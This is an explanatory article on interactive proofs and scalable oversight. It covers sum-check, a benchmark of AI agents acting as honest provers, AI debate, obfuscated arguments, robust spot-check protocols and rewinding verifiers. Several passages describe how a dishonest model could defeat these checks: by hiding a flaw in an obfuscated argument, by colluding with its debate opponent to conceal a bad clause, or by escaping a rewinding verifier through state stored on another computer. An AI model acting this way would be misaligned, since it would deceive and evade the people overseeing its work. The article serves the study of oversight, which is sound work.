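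Adi Shamir then extended the method to all of PSPACE, including the question of whether a Reversi player can force a win. Such questions alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply". In the polynomial, "for every y" multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" combines them with the rule for "or". Take the true statement that for every x there is a y that differs from x. The polynomial for "x differs from y" is x + y − 2xy, which equals x at y = 0 and 1 − x at y = 1. "There is a y" therefore gives

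$$x + (1-x) - x(1-x) = 1 - x + x^2 .$$

This is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the product is 1 and the statement is true. But the degree in x has risen from 1 to 2. It can double with each further layer, so the polynomials would soon be too long to send. A simpler proof by Alexander Shen avoids this by replacing x² with x, which doesn't change the values at 0 or 1 and here reduces the polynomial to 1. Each replacement adds a round in which the verifier checks the replacement at a random number.

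Interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier exist only for problems in PSPACE. As Thaler explains, a program with polynomial memory can compute the best chance any prover has of being accepted by going through all possible messages and coin tosses, reusing its memory as it goes. Every problem in PSPACE also has such a proof, so IP, the class of problems with these proofs, equals PSPACE.

A verifier can check even more by questioning several provers that can't communicate and comparing their answers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that this method covers NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. If the provers share quantum entanglement, it even covers the halting problem.

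### The honest prover's workload

Soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but the honest prover may also need an enormous amount of it. In sum-check, the straightforward way to compute the first polynomial is to sum g over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings of the remaining variables.

The prover can need exponential time even when the original computation is quick. According to MIT, the prover in Shamir's protocol takes at least 2^(M·log T) time for a computation of T steps in M bits of memory. A laptop can run a million steps in 100 bits of memory in a fraction of a second, but proving the result would take at least about 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

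A faster way of counting solutions doesn't automatically give a faster prover, because after the first round random numbers have replaced some of the variables and the prover needs weighted sums instead of counts. Goenka and Jhanwar could speed up the prover for sparse formulas because the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis can also handle such weights. Their prover computes all its messages with at most n + 3m weighted sums.

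### Doubly-efficient proofs

In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the time of the original computation, and the verifier's time is much shorter than that computation. One of Thaler's examples counts the triangles in a graph, for instance the groups of three mutual friends among 1,024 people. Give each person a ten-digit binary number, and let f(a, b) be 1 if a and b are friends and 0 otherwise. The number of triangles is

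$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{a,b,c} f(a,b)\,f(b,c)\,f(a,c),$$

because the sum counts each triangle six times. Once f has been extended to a polynomial, sum-check can verify the sum in 30 rounds, one for each binary digit of a, b and c. A simple count goes through about 180 million groups of three, while the verifier mainly has to read a table of about a million entries. Each variable has degree 2, so the soundness error is at most 60/p. With p above 6·1,024³, that is less than one in a hundred million.

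*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gives a general method for verifying the output of circuits made of layers of simple gates. The prover claims a value for the output. Sum-check reduces each claim about a layer to claims about the layer below, until only claims about the inputs remain, which the verifier can check directly.

A small example from MIT's lecture notes helps explain why this process does not hide a lie. One layer has the values 1, 0, 1 and 0 at the positions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The simplest polynomial with these values is 1 − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the coordinates. If a prover changes the second value to 1, the polynomial becomes 1 − u₁u₂. The two lists differ in one of four places, but modulo 17 the polynomials differ at 256 of the 289 points. A check at a random point is therefore likely to reveal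 the change, and a larger prime makes this more likely.

The verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit, so the circuit must be regular enough for a program with very little memory to describe. MIT estimates that the proof for a circuit with about a million gates and 20 layers would be a few kilobytes.

This method is best for computations that many processors could share, because these have few layers and the verifier's time grows with the number of layers. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers polynomial-time computations that use little memory, even if they consist of a long chain of dependent steps. The table compares the resources required, where n is the input length.

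| Protocol | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | T steps in M bits of memory, with M polynomial in n | 2^(M·log T) or more | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | Regular circuits with S gates in D layers | polynomial in S | n times a polynomial in D and log S | D times a power of log S |
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum | Polynomial time, with memory up to a small power of n | polynomial in n | almost proportional to n | constant |

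All three protocols need a complete description of the computation, so they don't directly cover one that consults an oracle such as human judgement.

In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that any problem with such a proof must be tractable, because one program could play both parts and see whether the verifier accepts. An AI agent can therefore act as an honest prover only for claims that, roughly, it could work out itself. The exception is a prover with secret information about the input, such as the prime factors that were multiplied to produce it.

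### Testing AI agents as provers

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents MERLIN-BENCH, a benchmark that tests AI agents as honest provers. Its 100 cases come from 15 problem families and are divided into three tiers.

| Tier | Cases | What the agent has to send | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | A single certificate | The largest flow through a network, with a cut that proves no larger flow exists |
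| 2 | 40 | Replies to a verifier's random challenges | Graph non-isomorphism, sum-check, layered circuits |
| 3 | 24 | A proof for existing software | Lean, Dafny and DRAT, with eight cases each |

The agent gets the problem, written instructions for the protocol and access to a verifier running on the same computer. It has ten minutes and one attempt. Self-proving models are trained to satisfy one verifier, whereas these agents have to work out each protocol from the instructions.

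Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure how often agents can prove true claims, not how reliably the verifiers reject false ones. For false claims, Shu and colleagues rely on mathematical proofs that every tier 2 protocol has a soundness error below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million.

Each case has a hidden structure that makes the honest prover's work manageable, since it might otherwise take exponential time. In one graph case, the first graph is a prism, made of two rings of r points with a line between each pair of matching points. The second is a single ring of 2r points, with a line from each point to the one opposite. Every point in both graphs has three lines, and r is an odd number between 701 and 1,001. Colouring the single ring's points alternately black and white makes every line join different colours. No black-and-white colouring does this for the prism, because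 each of its rings has an odd number of points. An agent that notices this difference can identify all 24 renamed graphs in the challenge by trying to colour each one with two colours.

In one sum-check case, the sum has 2³⁸⁴ terms, but the polynomial is a product of 384 functions A₁, A₂ and so on, each of a single variable. The sum is then

$$\prod_{v=1}^{384}\big(A_v(0)+A_v(1)\big),$$

which takes fewer than 800 additions and multiplications. The agent has to discover this for itself.

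An AI agent constructed the cases, and people reviewed them. A case qualified only if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it when given the reference solution and at least one weaker model failed without the solution. The scores therefore don't measure how well agents would do on typical problems. The selection may also favour Sol, because the builders didn't check whether other models could finish in time.

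### Results for ten models

The table shows how many cases each agent passed in one run. DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice because the team tested it with two *harnesses*, which are software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 36) | Tier 2 (of 40) | Tier 3 (of 24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
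| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex harness | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The agents' scores differ far more on the multi-round cases in tier 2 than on the certificates in tier 1. Shu and colleagues ran two of the models, Sol and Terra, three times each. Sol passed 62.0 ± 2.0 cases and Terra 41.3 ± 2.9 (mean ± standard deviation). On the multi-round cases, Sol averaged 21.0 and Terra 9.3. Sol's 24 in the table was therefore above its average, and its overall lead of three cases over Claude 5 Opus could be due to chance. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably pass more cases.

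### Wrong methods and broken protocols

An agent can fail by never finding a workable method or by making a mistake in carrying one out. The team classified the tier 2 runs of Sol and Terra by how far the agent got in each one.

| Outcome in 40 multi-round cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
| Suitable method, but no accepted proof | 8 | 7 |
| No suitable method | 8 | 24 |

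Errors in following the protocol or using the tools, such as malformed messages and lost challenges, occurred in 7 of Sol's 16 failed runs and 18 of Terra's 31, sometimes together with a wrong method. In sum-check, for instance, each polynomial depends on all the earlier random challenges, so an agent that loses one can't continue, even if it knows how to compute the sum.

The time limit may also have caused some of the failures. Sol's failed runs lasted an average of 532 seconds of the 600-second limit, while its successful runs averaged 269. The scores don't measure what the agents could prove in several hours.

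### Tools and hints

The agents relied heavily on writing and running code. On 18 cases from tier 1, Shu and colleagues removed all tools except the connection to the verifier. Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. They didn't repeat this test on the multi-round cases, but those can involve hundreds of rounds of arithmetic with 61-bit numbers, so tools probably matter at least as much there.

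They also gave Terra three kinds of hint on the 40 multi-round cases.

| Hint | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| A general method for the type of problem | 9 |
| The hidden structure of the case and a strategy for using it | 22 |

The general method helped Terra choose a suitable approach. The number of cases without a suitable approach fell from 24 to 18, but the number with a suitable approach and no accepted proof rose from 7 to 13. Given the hidden structure, Terra passed about as many cases as Sol did without hints. It still failed 18, so having a way to solve a problem was often not enough to produce a proof.

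Experience with these protocols may help with other kinds of proof. Sol wrote a study guide based on its attempts at the first two tiers, and Terra read it before attempting 48 tasks in Lean, Dafny and DRAT. Terra passed 51.4% of them, compared with 36.1% after reading a guide written without such attempts. Sol improved from 64.6% to 72.9%, but this gain was smaller than the variation between its runs. On Dafny tasks from the AlgoVeri benchmark, Sol's guide raised Terra's score from 74.0% to 77.9% but lowered Sol's from 84.4% to 83.1%.

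The team also proposes a test that could use unsolved problems. If a yes/no problem is in PSPACE, so is the problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, and both therefore have interactive proofs. An agent could try to prove each answer in a separate session and would score only if the verifier accepted exactly one. One candidate is John Conway's 99-graph problem, which asks whether a 99-point graph exists in which any two linked points have exactly one common neighbour and any two unlinked points have exactly two. The examiner wouldn't need to know the answer, because an accepted proof would settle it, apart from the protocol's tiny soundness error.

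## Checking a long contract with few human judgements

Sum-check and the protocols built on it need a complete description of the computation they check. Nobody can write one for the judgement that a clause in a contract is clear and fair. If a model drafts a contract of 5,000 clauses, a lawyer who spends two minutes judging each one would need about 167 hours. The client would prefer to have AI systems do most of the work and ask the lawyer only a few questions, but still have a guarantee about the result.

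### Human judgement as an oracle

*How to Avoid Debate*, which Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, treats such a check as an *oracle-aided computation*. An ordinary program C selects the questions and computes a result from the answers. The lawyer is the oracle O, which answers each question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. C^O(x) is the program's result for a contract x. For example, C could query O on whether each clause is acceptable and approve the contract if at least 4,750 of the 5,000 answers are yes. An oracle can also stand for a database or the web.

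A proof system *relativizes* if its completeness and soundness hold for computations that query an oracle, whatever the oracle is. The proof that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because sum-check replaces variables that are 0 or 1 with random numbers such as 20 and 7. This works for "x and y", since the polynomial xy has a value at those numbers. A lawyer's answers also define a polynomial. For questions that are two bits long, it is

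$$O(0,0)(1-x)(1-y) + O(0,1)(1-x)y + O(1,0)x(1-y) + O(1,1)xy .$$

But its value at x = 20 and y = 7 depends on all four answers. For a clause of 100 characters, or 800 bits, the value would depend on the lawyer's opinions of all 2⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. The verifier could avoid asking for these opinions only if it could "read the code" of human judgement, in the words of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). No proof, however clever, can avoid the problem for every oracle. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ when programs can query a random oracle, which answers each question by an independent coin toss.

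### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different approach in 2018. In *debate*, two AI models defend opposite answers, and a judge with little time decides who wins. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 4,750 of the 5,000 clauses are acceptable, so the contract passes, while the true number is 4,749. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice splits the clauses into two halves and states a count for each, say 2,380 and 2,370. The counts must add up to her total.
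2. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. If the true counts are 2,380 and 2,369, he picks the second.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until one clause is left.
4. The judge asks the lawyer about that clause. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the lawyer's.

A false total can't be the sum of two true counts, so Bob always has a false count to pick. After 13 rounds, Alice has to defend a false claim about a single clause. If her total is true, she can give true counts throughout, and Bob can't win. The lawyer answers one question instead of 5,000, even though a single clause decides the outcome.

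The same method works for any computation. Alice claims that a program gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" in T steps, and she states what its memory contains halfway through. Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left. A program with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible memory states, so it either stops within about 2^M steps or repeats itself forever. About M rounds are therefore enough, with messages of about M bits, and debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs can't. The method relativizes because the judge can query the oracle when the last disputed step is an oracle query.

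In the 2018 paper's experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only six of them. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges and compared debates between language models with direct answers from the judge. Li and colleagues regard such studies as some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges. The studies don't test the theorem, which assumes that the debaters follow a strict protocol and that at least one of them plays perfectly.

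### Efficient honest debaters

For some problems in PSPACE, playing perfectly takes exponential time, because an honest Bob may have to run an enormous computation to find out which half is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this requirement for problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of the oracle. Let A and B be the honest strategies and V the judge. There are two thresholds c and s, with c greater than s by a constant, such that

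$$\begin{aligned}\text{if the claim is true, for every } B':&\quad \Pr(V \text{ accepts after } A \text{ debates } B') \ge c,\\ \text{if it is false, for every } A':&\quad \Pr(V \text{ accepts after } A' \text{ debates } B) \le s .\end{aligned}$$

The honest strategies run in polynomial time, while A′ and B′ can have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* specifies that the judge should ideally ask only a constant number of questions. If the oracle's answers are partly random, the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result. The debate about the 5,000 clauses has these properties, because an honest debater only has to work out 5,000 answers and add them up.

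The drawback is that an honest debater must be able to produce the entire argument, down to every step that a person could judge. This is practical for 5,000 clauses but may be impossible when each claim rests on a hundred others, each of those on a hundred more, and so on. In that case, debaters would prefer to follow only the disputed branch of the argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters follow only one branch, a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw is hard to find. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To win,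 Bob has to pick an interval that does contain one, and keep doing so as the intervals get smaller. This amounts to factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so although Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong, he can't say where.

The problem doesn't contradict the theorem about doubly-efficient debate, because Alice can't write out a complete argument covering every number up to x. But it affects debates about human judgements, where a model could split a claim about a contract into many subclaims that neither debater can assess.

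### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
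3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the protocol draws answers to them at random from these probabilities. On average, Alice gains if the new probabilities show an error in the direction she named, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats for d levels. At the end, a human answer replaces the random draw.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error falls to about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to the error, so she earns very little from a flaw she can't locate.

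An honest Alice can also have trouble with this rule. If a claim depends on 100 subclaims that must all be true, a dishonest Bob can call it false and give each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. Every estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains little by correcting any of them. The protocol therefore requires claims to be *stable*. A claim is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

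Suppose an honest Alice can answer every subclaim, and her arguments are ρ-stable, each with probability at least 1 − γ over the inputs. Then with probability at least 1 − 2γ, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob with

$$\text{Alice's average reward} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta .$$

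When Bob uses this strategy, training that maximises reward will push Alice towards correct answers. The strategy needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² operations, each of which may call one of Alice's strategies. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step of the argument can have only a few subclaims.

The bound on Bob's side is an average over inputs, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this in the July 2026 version, which uses each subclaim's unconditional probability.

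### A worst-case version

Three of the corrected paper's authors had found and fixed the error. In October 2026 they published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In this protocol, which Li and colleagues describe, Alice gives a definite answer to each subclaim. Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. He gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and finds

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every set } B \text{ of answers whose reversal changes the conclusion.}$$

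This quantity is called the *fractional block sensitivity*. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form one of the sets B and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which answers are false.

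Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. The table compares two versions of this claim with one that is true only if all 99 subclaims are true.

| Alice's argument | Reversals that change the conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
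| All 99 subclaims are true, and all are needed | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

With a limit of 4, Alice may use the first argument but not the others. If each paper's reliability depends on 99 further subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, the tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom. One debate requires a person to answer only one of these questions and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. After 293 debates, the probability that Alice has avoided exposure every time is below 1%. This is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every false claim and every strategy.

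Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible when human judgement is a black box. If each of the argument's d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d answers to be right with probability 1 − δ. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, they need at least 63.

The false proof that x is prime now fails immediately, because it has a sensitivity of 10: it needs all ten intervals to be free of factors. A true claim also fails if Alice can only support it with an argument this sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

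### Why a single prover can't check everything

All these versions of debate rely on an honest opponent. Without one, a verifier can't check every oracle-aided computation efficiently. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 5,000 clauses are, and a verifier may ask the lawyer 50 questions. If every clause is good, an honest prover gets the contract accepted with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose one randomly chosen clause is bad. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one would if that clause were good. The verifier sees no difference unless it asks the lawyer about the bad clause, which it does with probability at most 50/5,000, or 1%. It therefore accepts the bad contract with probability at least about 66%. To reduce this to 1/3, it would have to ask about at least 1,667 clauses, whereas in a debate Bob would point to the bad clause.

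*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for every time bound t, there are t-step computations with queries to a random oracle that no verifier can check using a number of questions that grows more slowly than t. Letting the verifier interact with the prover doesn't help. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because a dishonest prover only has to run the honest prover's program with one answer changed.

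The answers of a random oracle follow no pattern, whereas a lawyer will usually judge similar clauses alike. The theorem doesn't rule out a protocol that exploits this consistency. A relativizing protocol can't do so, since it has to work for every oracle.

### Robust computations and spot checks

*How to Avoid Debate* avoids the impossibility result by considering only *ε-robust* computations, whose result never changes when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must therefore be false, and the probability that k random checks find none of them is at most (1 − ε)^k.

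| Share of false answers | Checks to find one with 99% probability | Checks to miss with probability below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 |

About 460 checks are enough to detect a 1% rate of false answers with 99% probability, whether the contract has 5,000 clauses or five million. But one false answer among 5,000 is a rate of only 0.02%, and 460 checks of different clauses would find it 9% of the time.

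The program that requires 4,750 acceptable clauses isn't robust for every contract, since a contract with 4,749 can pass if one answer changes. But a contract with fewer than 4,700 acceptable clauses passes only if more than 1% of the answers are false, so spot checks can catch a false claim about it. The verifier therefore reliably rejects contracts with fewer than 4,700 acceptable clauses but may accept those with 4,700 to 4,749.

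The paper suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority answer from several people. That protects against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't make a strict requirement robust. If all 5,000 clauses must be acceptable, changing one answer in 5,000 can change the result. If three people judge each clause, changing two answers in 15,000, an even smaller share, can change it. The paper leaves open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

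### The protocol for independent questions

Spot checks alone aren't enough, because the prover could invent a list of answers that doesn't lead to the claimed result, or replace a question about a dangerous clause with one about a harmless clause. The protocol has to rule out both. Its simpler form assumes that the questions are *non-adaptive*, meaning that they depend only on the contract and not on earlier answers.

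1. The prover runs the computation and records the list Q of all questions and answers. It then convinces the verifier that Q leads to the claimed result, using an *interactive proof of proximity*. In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. In return, it has to reject only lists that differ from every acceptable list in more than a share ε of their entries.
2. The verifier tells the prover which entries it needs, and the prover sends them. The verifier puts each of these questions to the lawyer and rejects if any answer differs.
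3. The prover uses a doubly-efficient interactive proof to show that these are the questions the program really asks at those places. Working out the questions involves no human judgement, so the ordinary methods apply.

Suppose the true result is "reject". Because the computation is robust, changing at most a fraction ε of the entries in the true list still leads to "reject". The true list is therefore far from every acceptable list, and the check in step 1 would almost certainly fail on its entries. The prover could avoid this only by sending false entries, which steps 2 and 3 detect. If each of the two proofs has an error of at most 2^−(σ+2), the total error is at most 2^−(σ+1). With σ = 20, that is less than one in two million.

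### Checksums for questions that depend on answers

In many contracts, one judgement determines the next question. If the lawyer decides that clause 40 grants an exclusive licence, the program may ask whether clause 95 allows the client to end it. Otherwise, it asks a different question. Step 3 then fails, because the program can't work out the second question without the oracle's first answer.

Repeating the proof of proximity for each level of questions, from the last back to the first, is not enough, because each proof only shows that some list close to the true one would produce the questions the prover sent. A small change to the first level may produce quite different questions at the second, and the prover could choose whichever nearby list suits the entries the verifier wants to see.

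The protocol prevents this by making the prover send a *checksum* of each level's list at the start. The checksum is short, but two different lists that are both close to a third list always have different checksums. If a list can differ from the true one in at most one answer, two numbers are enough: the sum of the answers, and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, these are 3 and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Two different lists that are each within one change of the true list differ from each other in at most two places. If their first sums agree, the two differences must cancel, but then their second sums differ because the differences are at different positions. The protocol uses an error-correcting code to handle more changes.

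Each later proof also shows that the lists match their checksums. The prover may still have sent the checksum of a list with a few false answers, but it can no longer switch to another list. Robustness ensures that a small number of false answers across all levels doesn't change the result.

### What the protocols cost

The paper gives four protocols. In the table, n is the length of the contract, ℓ is the number of questions in the full computation, D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and d is the number of levels of questions. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the factors for reducing the error.

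| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | Provers with polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Provers with polynomial time | 1 | n | log n |

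In the first two protocols, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with ℓ, apart from logarithmic factors, but the verifier's computing time does. A computation that is 1% robust is also 0.1% robust, so the verifier could set ε to 0.1% instead of 1%. It would then need about ten times as many human judgements and spend about a tenth as much time on the part that grows with ℓ. Since a lawyer's time costs far more than a computer's, the larger ε will usually be better.

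The third protocol is closest to plain spot-checking. The prover first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole list. It then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result, and finally reveals the entries that the verifier chooses at random. Changing an entry after sending the fingerprint would require breaking the cryptography.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Instead of requiring robustness, the fourth protocol assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, which the verifier can query at any number. Suppose the oracle computes O(x) = x² modulo 101, and the program queries it at 3, 5 and 7. The polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1 takes these values at z = 1, 2 and 3, and F(z) = (2z + 1)² gives the answers 9, 25 and 49. The prover cryptographically commits to both polynomials and proves that the program reaches the claimed result with these queries and answers.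 The verifier then picks a random u and checks that F(u) = O(G(u)). If the prover changes any answer, its F is a different polynomial of degree at most 2. This polynomial agrees with the correct one at no more than 2 of the 101 possible values of u, so one query detects the change with probability at least 99/101.

Barbara and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to such oracles, because it relies on two oracles that differ in very few answers, and two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

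A database can be extended to a polynomial in this way, but someone trustworthy has to evaluate the polynomial at a random point, which generally requires reading the whole database. A lawyer is poorly suited to this task because they would have to answer a question that corresponds to no actual clause.

### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs the AI model on its own computer can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this instead of cryptography. The model computes its list, and the verifier saves the model's state. The verifier then requests entry 12, restores the saved state, requests entry 3,406, and so on. The model answers each question with no record of the others, so it can't adapt one answer to another. The verifier needs about 1/ε questions. After a preparation step that it performs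 once for each program, its running time no longer depends on ℓ. The computation only has to be robust for the particular contract.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations with up to 67 million oracle queries, using an image classifier as the oracle. The verifier made about 76 queries, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. With that many queries, the spot-check formula gives an error that small only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be false, so these computations were far more robust than most contracts are likely to be. With ε at 1%, the same error would take about 2,760 queries. The verifier ran faster than the full computation only when the computation made more than about seven million queries.

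The method isn't sound if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. For example, an agent that can write to a file on another computer could record each question there and read the file after being reset. But the method avoids cryptography, which Guan and colleagues see as an advantage because cryptography rests on unproved assumptions that AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. When they wrote, the AI-discovered refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was still under review. They noted that, if correct, it would also lead to a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem on which many digital signatures depend.

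### A truthful opponent or a robust contract

Debate can enforce a strict requirement with very few human judgements. If all 5,000 clauses must be acceptable, a capable opponent only has to name a bad one, while a relativizing protocol with one prover has to check a large share of them. But debate gives no guarantee if both models overlook the bad clause, or if both benefit from hiding it. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, as debate requires, but they may well have the same blind spots. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that debate assumes lying is harder than refuting a lie, which might not always be true.

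Robustness is easier to examine because it is a property of the program C, so people can analyse it before any model is involved. But it often doesn't hold for documents in which one sentence can be ruinous. A client could use spot checks for general quality, and a debate or a full human review for the clauses on liability and payment. The spot checks would still work if every available model were dishonest.

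In either approach, the honest model also needs the lawyer's answers. The theory allows it unlimited queries to the oracle, but in practice it would have to predict thousands of answers. A model that predicts 99.9% of them correctly would pass 460 checks only 63% of the time, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A verifier that allows a few mismatches would accept more honest proofs, but it would need more checks to be equally sound.

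Debate and single-prover protocols both define the correct result as C^O(x), so the lawyer's answers count as true. If the lawyer would approve a clause that hides a serious risk, a proof that the contract is acceptable is valid even though the contract is dangerous. The result also depends on which questions C includes. If C has no question about whether clauses 40 and 95 contradict each other, checking will not reveal that they do. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to verify a task when nobody can write down C.

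## People and language models as verifiers

A person who checks a model's derivation can be wrong, and so can a language model that reviews another model's code. In the contract protocols, by contrast, the lawyer's answers count as correct by definition. No theorem bounds, for every input, the chance that a human or model verifier accepts a false claim, as theorems do for Freivalds's test and sum-check. Researchers have tried to compensate by training verifiers against deceptive provers, measuring how often verifiers err, and giving people checks small enough to do reliably.

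### Prover–verifier games

A self-proving model needs a hand-written verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether two neural networks could learn a proof system by playing a game. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes/no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is right. Ideally, training ends at an *equilibrium*, where neither player gains by changing its strategy, and this equilibrium is a complete and sound proof system.

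Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on who commits to a strategy first and on whether the verifier already knows the question. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order of play | Is every valid proof system an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a valid proof system? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before seeing the question | yes | yes |
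| Both at once, before seeing the question | yes | no |
| Prover first, then verifier, then the question | no | no |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the question | no | no |

When the verifier goes first, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the verifier picks the strategy that earns it the most reward given the prover's best response. If a prover can fool the verifier, or can't prove some true claim to it, the verifier earns less than it would with a sound and complete strategy, because the prover would then respond with correct proofs. This argument assumes that such a strategy is available.

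If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" half the time, and the verifier ignores all messages and always gives "yes" a probability of 50%. The prover then gains nothing by sending good proofs, and without good proofs in the messages, the verifier has no reason to start reading them.

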